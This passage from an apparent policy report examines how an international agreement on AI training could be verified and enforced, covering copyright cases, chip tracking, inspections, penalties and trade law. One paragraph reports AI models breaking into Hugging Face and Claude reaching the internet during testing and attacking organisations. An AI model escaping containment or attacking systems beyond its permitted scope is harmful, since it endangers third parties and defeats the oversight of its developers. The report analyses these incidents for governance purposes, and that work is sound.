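In its remaining copyright claim, Getty argued that Stable Diffusion was itself an "infringing copy", because making it in the UK would have infringed copyright, and that Stability had imported it. The judge accepted that a downloadable file could count as an imported article. But she held that an infringing copy must at some point have contained a copy of the work, and Stable Diffusion's parameters never had. She gave Getty permission to appeal because reasonable lawyers could disagree on the point, and the Court of Appeal was due to hear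 the case in 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions*. A win for Getty could make it risky to distribute models in Britain that developers had trained abroad on unlicensed work, but it would not revive the training claim.

The University of London's *AI, Copyright and the Limits of UK Law* (2026) concludes that UK copyright law will not apply to companies that train abroad. Wiggin's *AI and Copyright* explains that the UK government has left the question to the courts for now. A treaty could do better by attaching the duty to the model, as the EU does with its training summaries, so that the rules apply without proof of where the training took place.

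Getting the evidence would still be difficult. According to BusinessCloud, Getty said it had spent millions of pounds pursuing a single company, and it asked governments for stronger transparency rules. If patients in country B sued over Wren, the invented medical model, they would have the same trouble getting the broker's invoice from country A. An agreement could require developers to declare where each training run took place, and require the host country's regulator to collect the records within, for example, 30 days of a request from another party. However, country A's regulator might not search thoroughly.

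### One dataset, several verdicts

Even with complete records, two countries can disagree about whether the same data was copied legally. According to A&O Shearman's *Training and deploying AI models around the world*, Japan and Singapore allow copying works for computer analysis, including for commercial purposes. The EU allows it unless the owner has opted out, and the UK allows it only for non-commercial research.

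If a company had a million news photographs and their owners had all opted out, it could therefore probably train on them lawfully in Singapore, but would need licences in France. In the United States, the result might depend on the judge. In 2025 one federal judge in California accepted Anthropic's fair use defence for training on books it had acquired lawfully, but not for the pirated books it had collected. Another judge thought fair use would probably fail in a case against Meta, because AI models could flood the market for books, but ruled for Meta on other grounds.

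These differences give developers a reason to train in some countries rather than others. The UK government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) predicts that most training will take place in the most permissive countries. A developer gets the full benefit only if it keeps every copy there, because an engineer who downloads the photographs to a laptop in Paris has made a copy in France.

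Courts also disagree about what a trained model contains. In *GEMA v OpenAI*, a German court found that a language model had retained copies of song lyrics, whereas the English judge in Getty's case against Stability AI found no copies in Stable Diffusion. Both could be right, since the models and evidence differed and Getty had accepted that Stable Diffusion's parameters held no copies of its pictures. But drafters should avoid a rule that depends on whether a model "contains" its training data.

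Assessors should probably certify facts and let each country decide whether the training was legal. For example, a certificate could state that a developer copied photographs in Singapore in March 2026 to train a model, that the owners had opted out, and that the developer had no licences. Singapore could accept the model and the EU could refuse it based on the same certificate. Developers would dislike this because they might have to train separate versions for different markets, but it would stop a certificate from one country from being mistaken for legal approval in another.

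### Trade secrets, data-export laws and military work

Inspectors who want to see training records will face laws against disclosing them. American financial regulators had this problem with China for more than a decade. The inspectorate that the United States created after the Enron scandal must inspect the firms that audit companies listed on American stock exchanges. China would not let it see the files on Chinese companies, partly on the grounds that they might contain state secrets. In 2020 Congress threatened to remove those companies from American exchanges. China agreed to inspections in August 2022, and American inspectors spent about nine weeks that autumn reviewing files in Hong Kong. In December the inspectorate said it had received complete access for the first time.

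The case is encouraging because the secrecy objection became negotiable once refusal had serious consequences. However, an audit file mostly reveals how a company handles its money, while a training log could help a rival build the same model. China and the United States might both demand more in return for access to their training logs.

Data-export laws are easier to deal with, because a treaty can supply the permission they require. China's Data Security Law forbids organisations to give data stored in China to foreign courts or law-enforcement agencies without government approval. EU privacy law generally recognises a foreign order to hand over personal data only if it rests on an international agreement. Since April 2025, American rules have banned or restricted commercial deals that would give China access to health data on more than 10,000 Americans, a threshold that Wren's 40,000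 patient records would exceed.

Drafters could also avoid most data transfers by having inspectors check the data where it is stored. An inspector in country A could check 4,000 patient records there against their consent forms and take away only the number of records that failed.

Inspectors can also lose their work if they rely on computers provided by the company they are inspecting. When *The New York Times* sued OpenAI, its experts searched the company's training data on machines that OpenAI provided. In November 2024, after more than 150 hours of searching, the newspaper's lawyers told the court that OpenAI's engineers had erased search results from one machine, apparently by accident. OpenAI blamed a change the newspaper's side had requested. Treaty inspectors should at least keep their own copy of their notes and results.

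The Chemical Weapons Convention lets a factory protect unrelated secrets during certain inspections by covering equipment and logging off computers. This works because the inspectors are looking for chemicals. Inspectors of AI training need to see what is on the computers, so this approach is of limited use to drafters of an AI agreement.

Military work will probably stay fully exempt from inspection, as it is under the Council of Europe's AI convention. Developers could stretch this exemption to cover other work. Wren's developer, for example, could take a small army contract to summarise notes from field hospitals, then claim that its whole training record was classified.

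Nuclear inspections offer a partial answer. Under the standard agreements with the International Atomic Energy Agency, a country may withdraw nuclear material from inspection for a permitted military use, such as a submarine reactor. It must tell the agency how much it is withdrawing, and inspections resume when the material returns to peaceful use. An AI agreement could likewise let a country declare a military training run without describing it. The resulting model could not be certified for civilian sale until an assessor had examined all its training. However, some governments would refuse to admit even that a run existed.

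### Datasets that no longer exist

An inspector who gets permission to examine training data may find that it no longer exists. Court papers made public in 2024 showed that OpenAI had deleted two collections of books used to train GPT-3. OpenAI said it had deleted them because it no longer used them. The employees who had assembled the collections had also left the company.

Publishers sometimes have good reason to withdraw data. Getty's case involved LAION-5B, a public list of links to billions of captioned images on the web. Its publisher took it offline in December 2023, after Stanford researchers found that some links led to child sexual abuse material, and later released a cleaned version. But even a complete list of links is poor evidence, because the linked images change or disappear. The judge said she could not determine from the evidence how many Getty works Stability had used.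 By December 2025, all the versions of Stable Diffusion in dispute had also been retired.

The obvious remedy is to make developers keep the training files for a fixed time, such as five years after they stop selling the model. Text is cheap to store, since 10 trillion tokens take up roughly 40 terabytes, which fits on a few hard drives, but video takes far more space. An independent body could hold a sealed copy so that the developer could not secretly edit it. Patients might reasonably object to anyone keeping their medical records for longer, and nobody should keep illegal images as evidence. For these, the developer could keep hashes and a signed account of what it had removed, though this would be weaker evidence.

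None of this can recover data that developers deleted before the agreement. The parties would have to choose between banning older models, which would disrupt every hospital and company that used them, and letting developers sell them with a clear label that nobody had verified their training. The label seems more realistic, perhaps with an end date.

### Data inherited from other models

A developer can keep perfect records and still not know what its model has learned from, because much of the training data may come from other models. For example, Stanford researchers made Alpaca, a small chatbot, in 2023 by further training Meta's LLaMA model on 52,000 examples written by an OpenAI model.

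An assessor who tried to trace Alpaca's data would learn more about one of its two sources than the other. Meta had published a list of LLaMA's datasets, which included Books3, a collection of pirated books, but OpenAI had never published a full list for its model. A badly written rule would penalise Meta for its openness and approve OpenAI's model because nobody could prove a violation. An agreement should therefore treat unknown data at least as severely as known violations.

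Fairly Trained already applies its conditions to any model that supplies synthetic data. An international agreement could do the same, with each model's certificate naming the certificates of the models that supplied its synthetic data. The chain of certificates would end at the first model whose developer refused to cooperate or no longer existed.

The rule would also need to allow for developers collecting another model's outputs by accident. Any large collection of recent web pages contains text from chatbots, usually without a label, and no detector can reliably pick it out. A sensible rule would cover outputs that a developer deliberately collected from another model but exempt those picked up from the open web. A developer could exploit this exemption by publishing a model's outputs on a website and then scraping them.

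### Training that nobody declares

A developer can avoid inspection altogether by training on chips that the inspectors don't know about. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) examines how well an agreement could prevent this. (GPUs are the chips that developers most often use for training.) Any agreement that controls AI through its hardware has to stop people from using monitored chips to break the rules, bring newly made chips under monitoring, and find existing chips that are hidden. The paper concludes that as dangerous training comes to need less compute, the search for hidden chips will fail first.

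Koopmanschap and Barten use figures from the research group Epoch AI, which counted 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide and traced 15.7 million to the companies that owned them. That leaves 4.5 million, or 22%. Epoch attributed 1.12 million of these to China, and the other 3.36 million belong to smaller known companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think that much of the 4.5 million could also be traced, leaving about a million chips unaccounted for.

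If a million chips each did 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, together they could reach the EU's threshold for systemic risk, 10²⁵ operations, in about seven hours. But they are surely scattered among many owners, most of whom have nothing to hide. Even when a chip's owner is known, its location may not be. Epoch had matched only 15% of the 20.2 million chips to particular data centres, though it was looking just for large ones.

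Satellites can find large data centres by their cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100s, a common Nvidia chip, draws about 10 megawatts and needs big cooling towers or water-cooled machinery, which are unusual on a fairly small building. A site with 1,000 uses the same kind of cooling as a hospital or supermarket. A hundred chips fit in a 12-metre shipping container with ordinary air conditioning. In one study, a computer program that examined satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones.

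Four misses are too few to establish a firm limit, and intelligence agencies may do better than a public study. Still, small sites are also hard to identify from electricity records. Perhaps 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide draw more than 10 megawatts, few enough to investigate. But a site with 100 chips uses about as much power as a medium-sized business, and the United States alone has millions of such businesses.

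At the same rate of useful work, a data centre with 10,000 chips, about the smallest that satellites can reliably find, could reach the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations in about 29 days. Koopmanschap and Barten think that even a deliberately hidden site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips could not be ruled out, though one at the upper end would be difficult to hide.

The other two parts of the problem are more manageable. Inspectors can cut the power to a monitored data centre if all else fails. An agreement could track each new chip from the factory, because the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all the most advanced processors and the Dutch company ASML alone makes the machines needed to print them. If that worked, inspectors would have to search for hidden chips only when a country joined, and any chips still hidden would become less useful as they aged.

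Scher and Thiergart also prefer keeping track of chips to searching for secret data centres, partly because several small sites can train one model together. Inspectors could start by visiting declared sites, counting the chips and installing cameras. Later, a server at a known place could help verify a chip's location by sending it a message and timing its signed reply. No signal can travel faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a round trip of four milliseconds would mean the chip was no more than 600 kilometres away. As with other signed evidence from chips, this works only while the chip's key stays secret.

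Chip tracking would do nothing for Wren's patients, because training on their records took so little compute. Their best hope is still a whistleblower.

### Three inspections or seven

Governments have argued before about how much inspection an agreement needs. In the early 1960s the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Instruments abroad could detect explosions in the atmosphere, but an underground test could look like a small earthquake, so the Americans wanted inspectors to visit the sites of suspicious tremors. They first asked for about 20 visits a year, then came down to seven. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, feared that the inspectors would be spies and offered two or three.

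The number of inspections did make some difference. If five of 50 unexplained tremors in a year were secret tests, three inspections at randomly chosen sites would find at least one test about 28% of the time, and seven would do so about 55% of the time. Real inspectors would have done better by choosing the most suspicious tremors. Either number might have deterred a government that feared getting caught, but President Kennedy had to convince a sceptical Senate, and Khrushchev did not want foreigners near his military sites.

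They never agreed on a number. Instead, the treaty they signed in August 1963 banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each side could monitor from outside, and allowed tests underground. It greatly reduced radioactive fallout, but the nuclear powers went on to carry out more than a thousand underground tests.

Negotiators of an AI agreement could make a similar bargain by starting with rules that take little access to verify, such as requirements to declare large data centres and register new chips. These rules would be worth having, but developers might respond as the nuclear powers did and move the restricted work to where the rules did not apply, perhaps to smaller sites and later stages of training. A partial agreement should therefore include a date for negotiating the rest.

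### The Biological Weapons Convention

Governments can also agree to a ban without inspections. The Biological Weapons Convention, which came into force in 1975, forbids states to develop or possess germ weapons but created no inspectorate. A state that suspects another of breaking the ban can complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

The Soviet Union helped draft the Biological Weapons Convention and then expanded its germ weapons programme in secret, eventually employing tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed.

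Countries later tried to add inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention. After more than six years of negotiations, the United States rejected the draft protocol in July 2001. It argued that inspections would not catch cheats and would expose its biological defence work and its companies' trade secrets. AI companies and defence ministries would probably make the same arguments, and an agreement that left inspections until later might never get them.

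The convention still made germ weapons illegitimate and led many countries to pass laws against them. An AI agreement without inspections could similarly persuade honest governments to pass laws on consent and pay, but it would not reassure a government that thought its rival was cheating.

Verification is harder in biology than in AI in one respect. A lab can grow more bacteria from a small sample, using equipment that also makes vaccines. AI training depends on advanced chips, and inspectors could monitor their supply chain, at least while a few companies control it.

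### What political will can and cannot fix

Scher and Thiergart think that verifying many international agreements on AI is "likely feasible, even if it is needed very soon", provided that governments have substantial political will and the monitored countries participate to some extent. Their main reason is that inspections can often make up for missing technology.

The analysis assumes this political will rather than predicting it. Its examples also cover only finding chips, checking that known chips are not doing a large training run, and confirming the results of model tests. Its optimistic conclusions therefore do not cover consent or raters' pay, which are hard to check for other reasons.

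Verification may also be getting harder. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a dangerous ability, and better hardware fits more compute into less space. If the compute needed fell by two-thirds each year, a month-long run on 10,000 chips would need only about 120 chips after four years. Those would fit in roughly one shipping container, and the run would not be visible from space, however strong the political will to detect it.

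Koopmanschap and Barten still call control of hardware a promising way to enforce agreements. The sceptics are probably right that small hidden sites will become almost impossible to find, but hardware controls will probably work at large declared sites, as the optimists expect. This is a good reason to register chips early, while dangerous training still needs thousands of them. A register started after that number has fallen would miss many of the chips that could be used for such training.

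Several of the other obstacles are political, and governments could remove them without new technology. They could give each other's inspectors access to evidence, write exceptions into their data-export laws and limit what counts as military work. Differences over copyright are also political, but certificates limited to facts would let countries trade without settling them. Deleted datasets and untraceable text from other models are technical problems that may have no solution for models that already exist.

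Better ways of checking a training run without exposing trade secrets would make inspections easier for governments to accept, but the history of nuclear testing suggests that this may not be enough. By the 1990s scientists had become much better at telling explosions from earthquakes, and in 1996 governments agreed on a treaty banning all nuclear tests. Its monitoring network now has about 300 stations and detected all six of North Korea's declared tests. But the treaty has never entered into force, because several countries that must ratify it first, including the United States and China, have not done so.

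## Deciding on a breach and setting the penalty

A monitoring network can detect a nuclear test, but governments still have to decide how to respond. Likewise, when inspectors find undeclared data in a training run, the parties must decide whether anyone broke the agreement, whether to blame the developer or its government, and how severe the penalty should be.

The most detailed rules for judging breaches and setting penalties come from proposals to prevent superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people at every mental task. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a full treaty text in which a coalition led by the United States and China bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which accompanies the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds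 It, Everyone Dies*, is very similar but gives more countries a vote. Neither draft covers consent or raters' pay, but an agreement on ethical training could borrow much of their procedure.

### From a suspicion to a finding

Suppose a tester in country B gets Wren, the invented medical model, to output a real patient's record. Under both drafts, B would notify country A and the agreement's executive council. A would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which inspired this step, allows ten days. Five days makes sense for a dangerous ongoing training run, but A's regulator could hardly trace the consent of 40,000 patients in that time. A training standard could allow 30 days for questions about records, provided that B could suspend new sales of Wren in the meantime.

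If the explanation doesn't satisfy B, it can request a *challenge inspection*, a short-notice visit to a suspected site. A would have to open the site within 24 hours of the council's call, and officials from other parties could search anyone who left before then. Both A and B would have to approve the inspectors. These rules suit the search for hidden chips, which are hard to move in a day. But an engineer could delete the broker's files in minutes, so the developer should have to preserve its records as soon as there is a complaint, and the council should count missing files against the developer.

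Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council votes within 12 hours to stop it. But no state is known to have requested one since the convention took effect in 1997. Accusing another government is a serious diplomatic step, and that government may respond with its own accusation. Both AI drafts partly address this by letting their councils act on their own staff's analysis, without waiting for a complaint.

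The council would also decide whether a country had violated the agreement. Neither draft specifies how strong the evidence must be. A safer design would have technical experts establish the facts and governments vote only on the consequences. The body that enforces the Chemical Weapons Convention did roughly this with Syria. In 2020 its investigators concluded that the Syrian air force had used chemical weapons in three attacks in March 2017. That body's council gave Syria 90 days to declare its remaining weapons, and in April 2021 the member states suspended Syria's voting rights, four years after the attacks. The investigators could name a culprit only because the members had given them that power in 2018, after Russia vetoed the renewal of an earlier United Nations investigation.

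Neither draft allows an appeal to anyone outside the council. Wren's developer should be able to appeal to independent arbitrators, with a deadline so that the developer can't drag the case out. The model should stay off the market until the arbitrators rule.

The penalty should come with conditions for lifting it, because a government that doesn't know how to end a penalty has little reason to cooperate. The developer could sell Wren again once it had retrained the model without the patient records and passed a new assessment. If A's regulator had ignored complaints, A might also have to hire more inspectors and re-examine the developer's other models.

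### Most alarms could be false

Suppose that developers carry out 1,000 training runs in a year and 10 of them break the rules. An automatic check flags 90% of the violators and 5% of the rest. It therefore flags 9 guilty runs and, on average, 49.5 innocent ones. The share of flagged runs that are guilty is

9 / (9 + 49.5) ≈ 15%.

If the parties treated every alarm as a finding of breach, they would punish more than five innocent developers for each guilty one. Honest runs are so common that even a small error rate produces many false alarms. If 200 of the 1,000 runs broke the rules, the same check's alarms would be right about 82% of the time. An alarm should therefore carry more weight when the developer has a bad record.

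A second check with the same accuracy, applied only to the flagged runs, would leave about 8.1 guilty runs and 2.5 innocent ones, so about 77% of those still flagged would be guilty. This works only if the two checks make different mistakes. Two programs that analyze the same log will often make the same mistakes, so the second check should use different evidence, such as invoices or interviews.

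The drafts limit challenge inspections to 20 a year in any one country. If all 1,000 runs took place in country A and inspectors chose 20 flagged runs at random, they would find only about three of the nine guilty ones. Most of the innocent developers therefore have to be cleared first through simpler steps, such as a letter asking for documents.

### The EU's first case

The EU is in the early steps of such a procedure with OpenAI and Anthropic. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic said that its model Claude had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. The EU's AI Office found the documents the companies volunteered insufficient and sent them formal requests for information, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays reporting by Euronews.

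The requests went out in October. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that the European Commission was still assessing the replies on 6 December, and that formal investigations could begin that month or in January. That is about five months after the first disclosure. The pace may be reasonable for two incidents that are over, but a developer could finish a large training run in that time.

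*Article 92* of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission request access to a model's source code and appoint independent experts to evaluate the model. *Article 93* lets the Commission ask the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall it. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must give the developer its preliminary findings and a chance to respond. The EU's Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

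The AI Act makes obstruction an offence in itself, which is a useful feature for treaty drafters. The Commission can fine a developer that intentionally or negligently gives misleading information or refuses access to a model, as ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models* sets out. In Wren's case, proof that the developer had hidden the broker's invoice would be enough for a penalty.

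The case may still fail, because the AI Act exempts research and both incidents happened during tests. Stanciuc reports that the Commission might treat the incidents as failures to assess risk during internal research, but legal experts have questioned whether the Act covers such failures. The Council of Europe's AI convention has a similar exemption. An agreement on training should instead apply from the first day of a training run.

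### Penalties for companies and for states

| Penalty | Who bears it | When it works | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of certificate | A company, or every developer in a country | Buyers or laws require the certificate | Nobody asks for the certificate |
| Fine | A company | It has money or property where the fine is due | It treats the fine as a business cost |
| Exclusion from markets | A company or a country | It depends on exports | Its customers suffer too |
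| Limits on chips or cloud services | A company or a country | It needs more computing for its next model | It already has enough chips or makes its own |
| Loss of shared benefits | A country | It relies on shared funding, models or expertise | It is rich enough not to need them |
| Referral to the UN Security Council | A country | The permanent members agree | Any of the five vetoes action |

The agreement should normally penalise the company first, and the country only if its government failed to meet its obligations. If a country lost trading rights whenever its regulator caught a company cheating, the regulator would have a reason to stop looking.

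Fines are easy to scale. In the EU, the maximum depends on the offence. It is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, for banned uses of AI, and €15 million or 3%, whichever is higher, for developers of general-purpose models that break their obligations (Steptoe, *EU AI Act Decoded*). A general-purpose model developer with turnover below €500 million therefore faces a maximum of €15 million. A fine of that size could bankrupt a small developer, while 3% of turnover would probably be bearable for a large one.

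Unlike a fine, limits on chips make another violation harder to commit. Under Scher and colleagues' draft, the council could make a country give up AI hardware, and its verification tools could include a way to switch chips off remotely. But a limit on chips would barely hinder Wren's developer, which needed very little computing to train on the patient records. Switching off its existing chips would stop the developer, but would also cut off the hospitals that use Wren.

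*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) relies on the Security Council. Parties would report to the Council anyone they suspected of developing highly dangerous AI, and would settle disputes with each other by negotiation. The draft lists no penalties, so a breach by a permanent member, or by a country it protects, might have no consequence.

Both superintelligence drafts would let a party take "protective actions" as a last resort, including cyberattacks, seizing chips and military strikes on data centres. The party would need "credible evidence" of an attempt to build superintelligence, and the council would review the action afterwards. Scher and colleagues argue that states would defend themselves in this way whatever a treaty said, and that explicit rules make the threat clearer and misuse less likely. The argument has some force if the danger is human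 extinction. But a frightened government could treat weak evidence as credible, and an air strike can't be undone on appeal. An agreement on consent and pay should leave this clause out.

### How large a penalty has to be

A simple condition gives a rough idea of what would deter a developer that weighs costs against benefits:

*p* × *q* × *S* > *G*.

The expected penalty exceeds the gain from cheating when *p* × *q* × *S* > *G*, where *p* is the chance that someone detects the breach, *q* is the chance that the parties then impose the penalty, *S* is the size of the penalty, and *G* is the gain. If cheating would earn a developer $10 billion, and *p* is 0.5 and *q* is 0.4, *S* must exceed $10 billion / 0.2, or $50 billion.

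A fine of 3% of annual revenue could reach $50 billion only if the company's revenue were about $1.7 trillion. For a company with $50 billion in revenue, the maximum fine would be $1.5 billion. If the chance of being fined were one in five, that would deter only cheating worth less than $300 million. The EU's power to have a model withdrawn from the market is probably a much stronger deterrent than its fines. If the same company made a fifth of its sales in the EU, a one-year exclusion would cost it $10 billion in revenue.

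Better enforcement reduces the penalty needed. If *p* and *q* both rose to 0.9, the penalty would have to exceed only about $12 billion. Delay increases the penalty needed. If the company discounts future costs by 10% a year and expects to pay in five years, the threshold rises from $50 billion to about $80 billion. The parties can also reduce *G* by taking the model off the market before the company has earned much from it.

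Punishing innocent developers also weakens deterrence, because honest developers can no longer be sure of avoiding the penalty. If an honest developer has a chance *r* of being wrongly penalized, the condition becomes (*pq* − *r*) × *S* > *G*. With *r* at 0.05, the penalty needed in the example rises from $50 billion to about $67 billion. Careful findings are therefore fairer and also help to deter cheating.

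The formula is less useful for governments. A trade penalty of any size may fail to deter a state that expects a decisive military advantage from a secret training run, and its leaders may think they will never get caught. The parties need to detect such a run early enough to stop it.

### Automatic penalties and voted ones

The value of *q* depends heavily on who has to agree before a penalty applies. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a "Conditional AI Safety Treaty" that comes closest to an automatic response. Government safety institutes would test models above a compute threshold. If they judged a model's risk unacceptable, the parties "should ensure its development is paused", without a vote by diplomats first.

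| Proposal | Who decides | What follows | Can the accused block it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | A council that starts with the US and China, by consensus | More monitoring, loss of hardware, a call for sanctions, or advice to take protective actions | Yes, if it is the US or China |
| *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* | A 15-member council, by majority | The same list | Not by itself |
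| Scholefield and colleagues | Safety institutes | The parties pause the model's development | Its government could refuse to enforce the pause |

A pause stops a dangerous run but isn't a punishment, and Scholefield and colleagues list no penalty for a government that lets the run continue. The two superintelligence drafts list penalties, but state only that the council "can" take action and that its actions "may include" those on the list, so a council could find a serious violation and do nothing.

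Both drafts contain one nearly automatic rule. If the technical staff cannot get enough assurance that chips are not being used for forbidden work, the owner must switch them off. The staff need not prove a violation. In Scher and colleagues' version, however, either the United States or China could veto the staff's decision.

Automatic penalties are harder to bargain away, and they spare governments from having to accuse an ally. But they can punish an honest mistake as harshly as a fraud. The EU has tried to make its penalties for excessive government deficits more automatic. In 2003 finance ministers suspended the procedure against France and Germany, the two largest economies in the euro area. The EU later reversed the voting rule, so that a penalty recommended by the Commission would take effect unless a large majority of governments voted against it. Political pressure then shifted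 from the vote to the recommendation, and in 2016 the Commission itself recommended cancelling the fines for Spain and Portugal.

An AI agreement could make small, reversible penalties automatic and require votes for severe ones. For example, a developer that failed to produce consent forms by the deadline would lose its certificate the next day and get it back when it produced them. Before cutting off a country's chip supply, the council would hold a vote in which the accused country could not take part.

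### Whether to help or punish

Some scholars of international law think penalties get too much attention. In *On Compliance* (1993), Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes argued that states generally intend to keep the treaties they sign. States usually fail because the treaty is ambiguous, the government lacks the ability to carry it out, or the changes take time. Since sanctions are costly and governments rarely use them, Chayes and Chayes preferred to make states' behaviour visible, clarify the rules and help states that are struggling. If country A missed the patient records because its regulator had only three employees, cutting off its trade would not fix the staff shortage.

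Downs, Rocke and Barsoom replied in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996) that many treaties require states to do little more than they would have done anyway. High compliance with such treaties is therefore not evidence that punishment is unnecessary. A deeper agreement, which requires states to give up something valuable, makes cheating more tempting and so needs stronger enforcement. On this view, nearly every country might obey a rule to publish a vague summary of training data, but fewer would obey one that made their leading company retrain its best model.

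Scholefield and colleagues cite a 2022 review by Hoffman and others, which found that treaties were more effective when they concerned trade or finance and included enforcement mechanisms. This supports Downs and his co-authors, but not decisively, because governments may accept strong enforcement mainly where they already expect to comply.

The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that phased out CFCs, chemicals that damage the ozone layer, gives some support to both sides. It banned parties from importing CFCs from countries outside the treaty, and later from exporting CFCs to them. The bans also covered products that contained CFCs, such as refrigerators. A country that refused to join risked losing customers and supplies, and eventually every UN member joined. The trade bans probably helped, but poorer countries also received money to switch, and substitutes became available, so researchers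 can't easily separate the effects.

In 1995 Russia announced that it would miss the deadline for ending CFC production, largely because its economy had collapsed and it lacked the capacity to comply. The other parties restricted its exports of the chemicals and made international aid depend on its progress. Donors then helped pay to close the factories, and Russia ended production in 2000. The case offers evidence for both Chayes and Chayes, who could cite the aid, and Downs and his co-authors, who could cite the conditions.

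An AI agreement will need both help and penalties, so the finding should state why the breach happened. A government that reports its own failure and lacks trained staff should get help and a deadline. If a government hid a dataset from inspectors, more training would only make its officials better at hiding things, so it should face a penalty straight away.

The Montreal Protocol also shows the limits of trade bans based on how something was made. The parties considered banning goods that were made with CFCs but no longer contained them, such as circuit boards cleaned with a CFC solvent. In 1993 they decided that this was not feasible. A ban on models trained on stolen records would raise a similar problem, since a customs officer cannot tell how a circuit board was cleaned or how a model was trained.

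### Whether trade law permits import bans

A ban on foreign models could also break the rules of the World Trade Organization (WTO). Its members generally may not ban imported goods, or treat them worse than similar domestic ones, unless an exception applies. Country A could argue that Wren works just as well as a rival model trained with consent, so B has no right to treat them differently.

WTO judges have accepted some bans based on how a product was made. In the 1990s the United States banned shrimp from countries that did not require nets with an escape hatch for sea turtles. In 1998 the WTO's Appellate Body accepted that such a ban could qualify under the exception for conserving natural resources, but ruled against how the United States had applied it. American officials had given some countries much less time to adapt than others, and had refused shrimp caught with the right nets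 only because the country of origin was uncertified. The United States then made its rules more flexible, and the revised version survived a second challenge in 2001.

That ruling suggests a legal risk for the jurisdictional certification described earlier, under which members would restrict AI trade with any uncertified country. A developer in such a country could lose its customers even if it had obtained every consent. The parties could reduce the risk by letting such a developer apply for its own certificate. They should also accept foreign rules that achieve the same result, give every country the same time to adapt, and hold their own developers to the same standard.

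Hospitals that use Wren over the internet are probably buying a service, and different WTO rules apply to services. How far B must open its market depends on what it promised for that type of service. The exceptions allow measures needed to enforce laws that protect personal data, which would suit a ban based on the patient records. There is also an exception for public morals. When the EU used this defence for its ban on seal products, WTO judges accepted it in principle but found fault with how the EU applied the ban. A government excluding a model because its raters earned too little would probably have to rely on public morals too, and its case would be less certain.

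Parties to an AI agreement could give up their right to complain to the WTO about one another's trade bans, but this would not bind WTO members outside the agreement. The WTO could grant a waiver, as it did in 2003 for the Kimberley Process, a diamond certification scheme whose members refuse to trade diamonds with non-members. However, other WTO members would have to approve the waiver, and they might include the countries that the AI agreement was meant to exclude.

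A complaint might never reach a final ruling. The WTO's Appellate Body has lacked the judges to hear appeals since December 2019, because the United States blocked new appointments. A government that loses the first round can often stall the case by appealing, so the risk of retaliation may matter more in practice than the law.

### Penalising the United States or China

Under Scher and colleagues' draft, nobody could formally penalise the United States or China without its consent. Each would have to agree to any finding against itself, and even to an inspection of its own sites. The reasoning is that neither would join otherwise. Each would run its own verification effort with full access to the coalition's information, and could respond on its own if the other cheated. This arrangement might preserve a bargain between two rivals who both fear superintelligence, but it would do little for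 patients in a small country if their records had been used to train an American or Chinese model.

In the other draft, a majority of the 15 council members could find against either country. But getting a great power to comply would be harder. In 1986 the International Court of Justice ruled that the United States had broken international law in Nicaragua, and the United States vetoed a Security Council resolution calling on it to comply. In 2016 an international tribunal rejected most of China's claims in the South China Sea, and China refused to accept the decision.

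Large markets have sometimes had more success. After the WTO ruled against American steel tariffs in 2003, the EU prepared tariffs on $2.2 billion of American goods, many of them from politically important states. President George W. Bush lifted the steel tariffs before the EU's took effect. The EU could threaten similar tariffs over AI training, but the country it threatens can retaliate. In August 2025 President Trump threatened to impose tariffs and limit chip exports to countries whose digital rules he considered unfair to American companies. China restricted exports of rare-earth metals, which many industries need, during its trade dispute with the United States that year.

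Publicity may sometimes end a breach when a penalty would not. *An Unexpected and Persistent Increase in Global Emissions of Ozone-Depleting CFC-11* (Montzka et al., 2018) reported that emissions of a chemical banned under the Montreal Protocol were rising. The following year, Rigby and colleagues traced 40% to 60% of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese government stepped up its inspections, and global emissions soon fell sharply, although the other parties never imposed a sanction.

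China had less to lose in that case than it would by giving up a leading AI model. The scientists could also gather evidence independently, by measuring the gas from monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan. No instrument abroad can detect a missing consent form, so publicizing a breach in AI training would depend on whistleblowers and on assessors with the right to publish their findings.

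## Bringing countries in and dealing with those that leave

An agreement's penalties apply only to countries that join it, and most treaties let members leave. An agreement on AI training would achieve little if the United States and China stayed out, or if a government could withdraw as soon as inspectors found a violation.

AI diplomacy in 2026 suggests three ways to bring countries in: the UN's universal forums, a narrow deal between the United States and China on AI incidents, and coalitions of like-minded states. *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), from New York University's Center on International Cooperation, describes diplomacy moving at all three scales at once. None has yet produced binding rules on training.

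### A universal treaty through the United Nations

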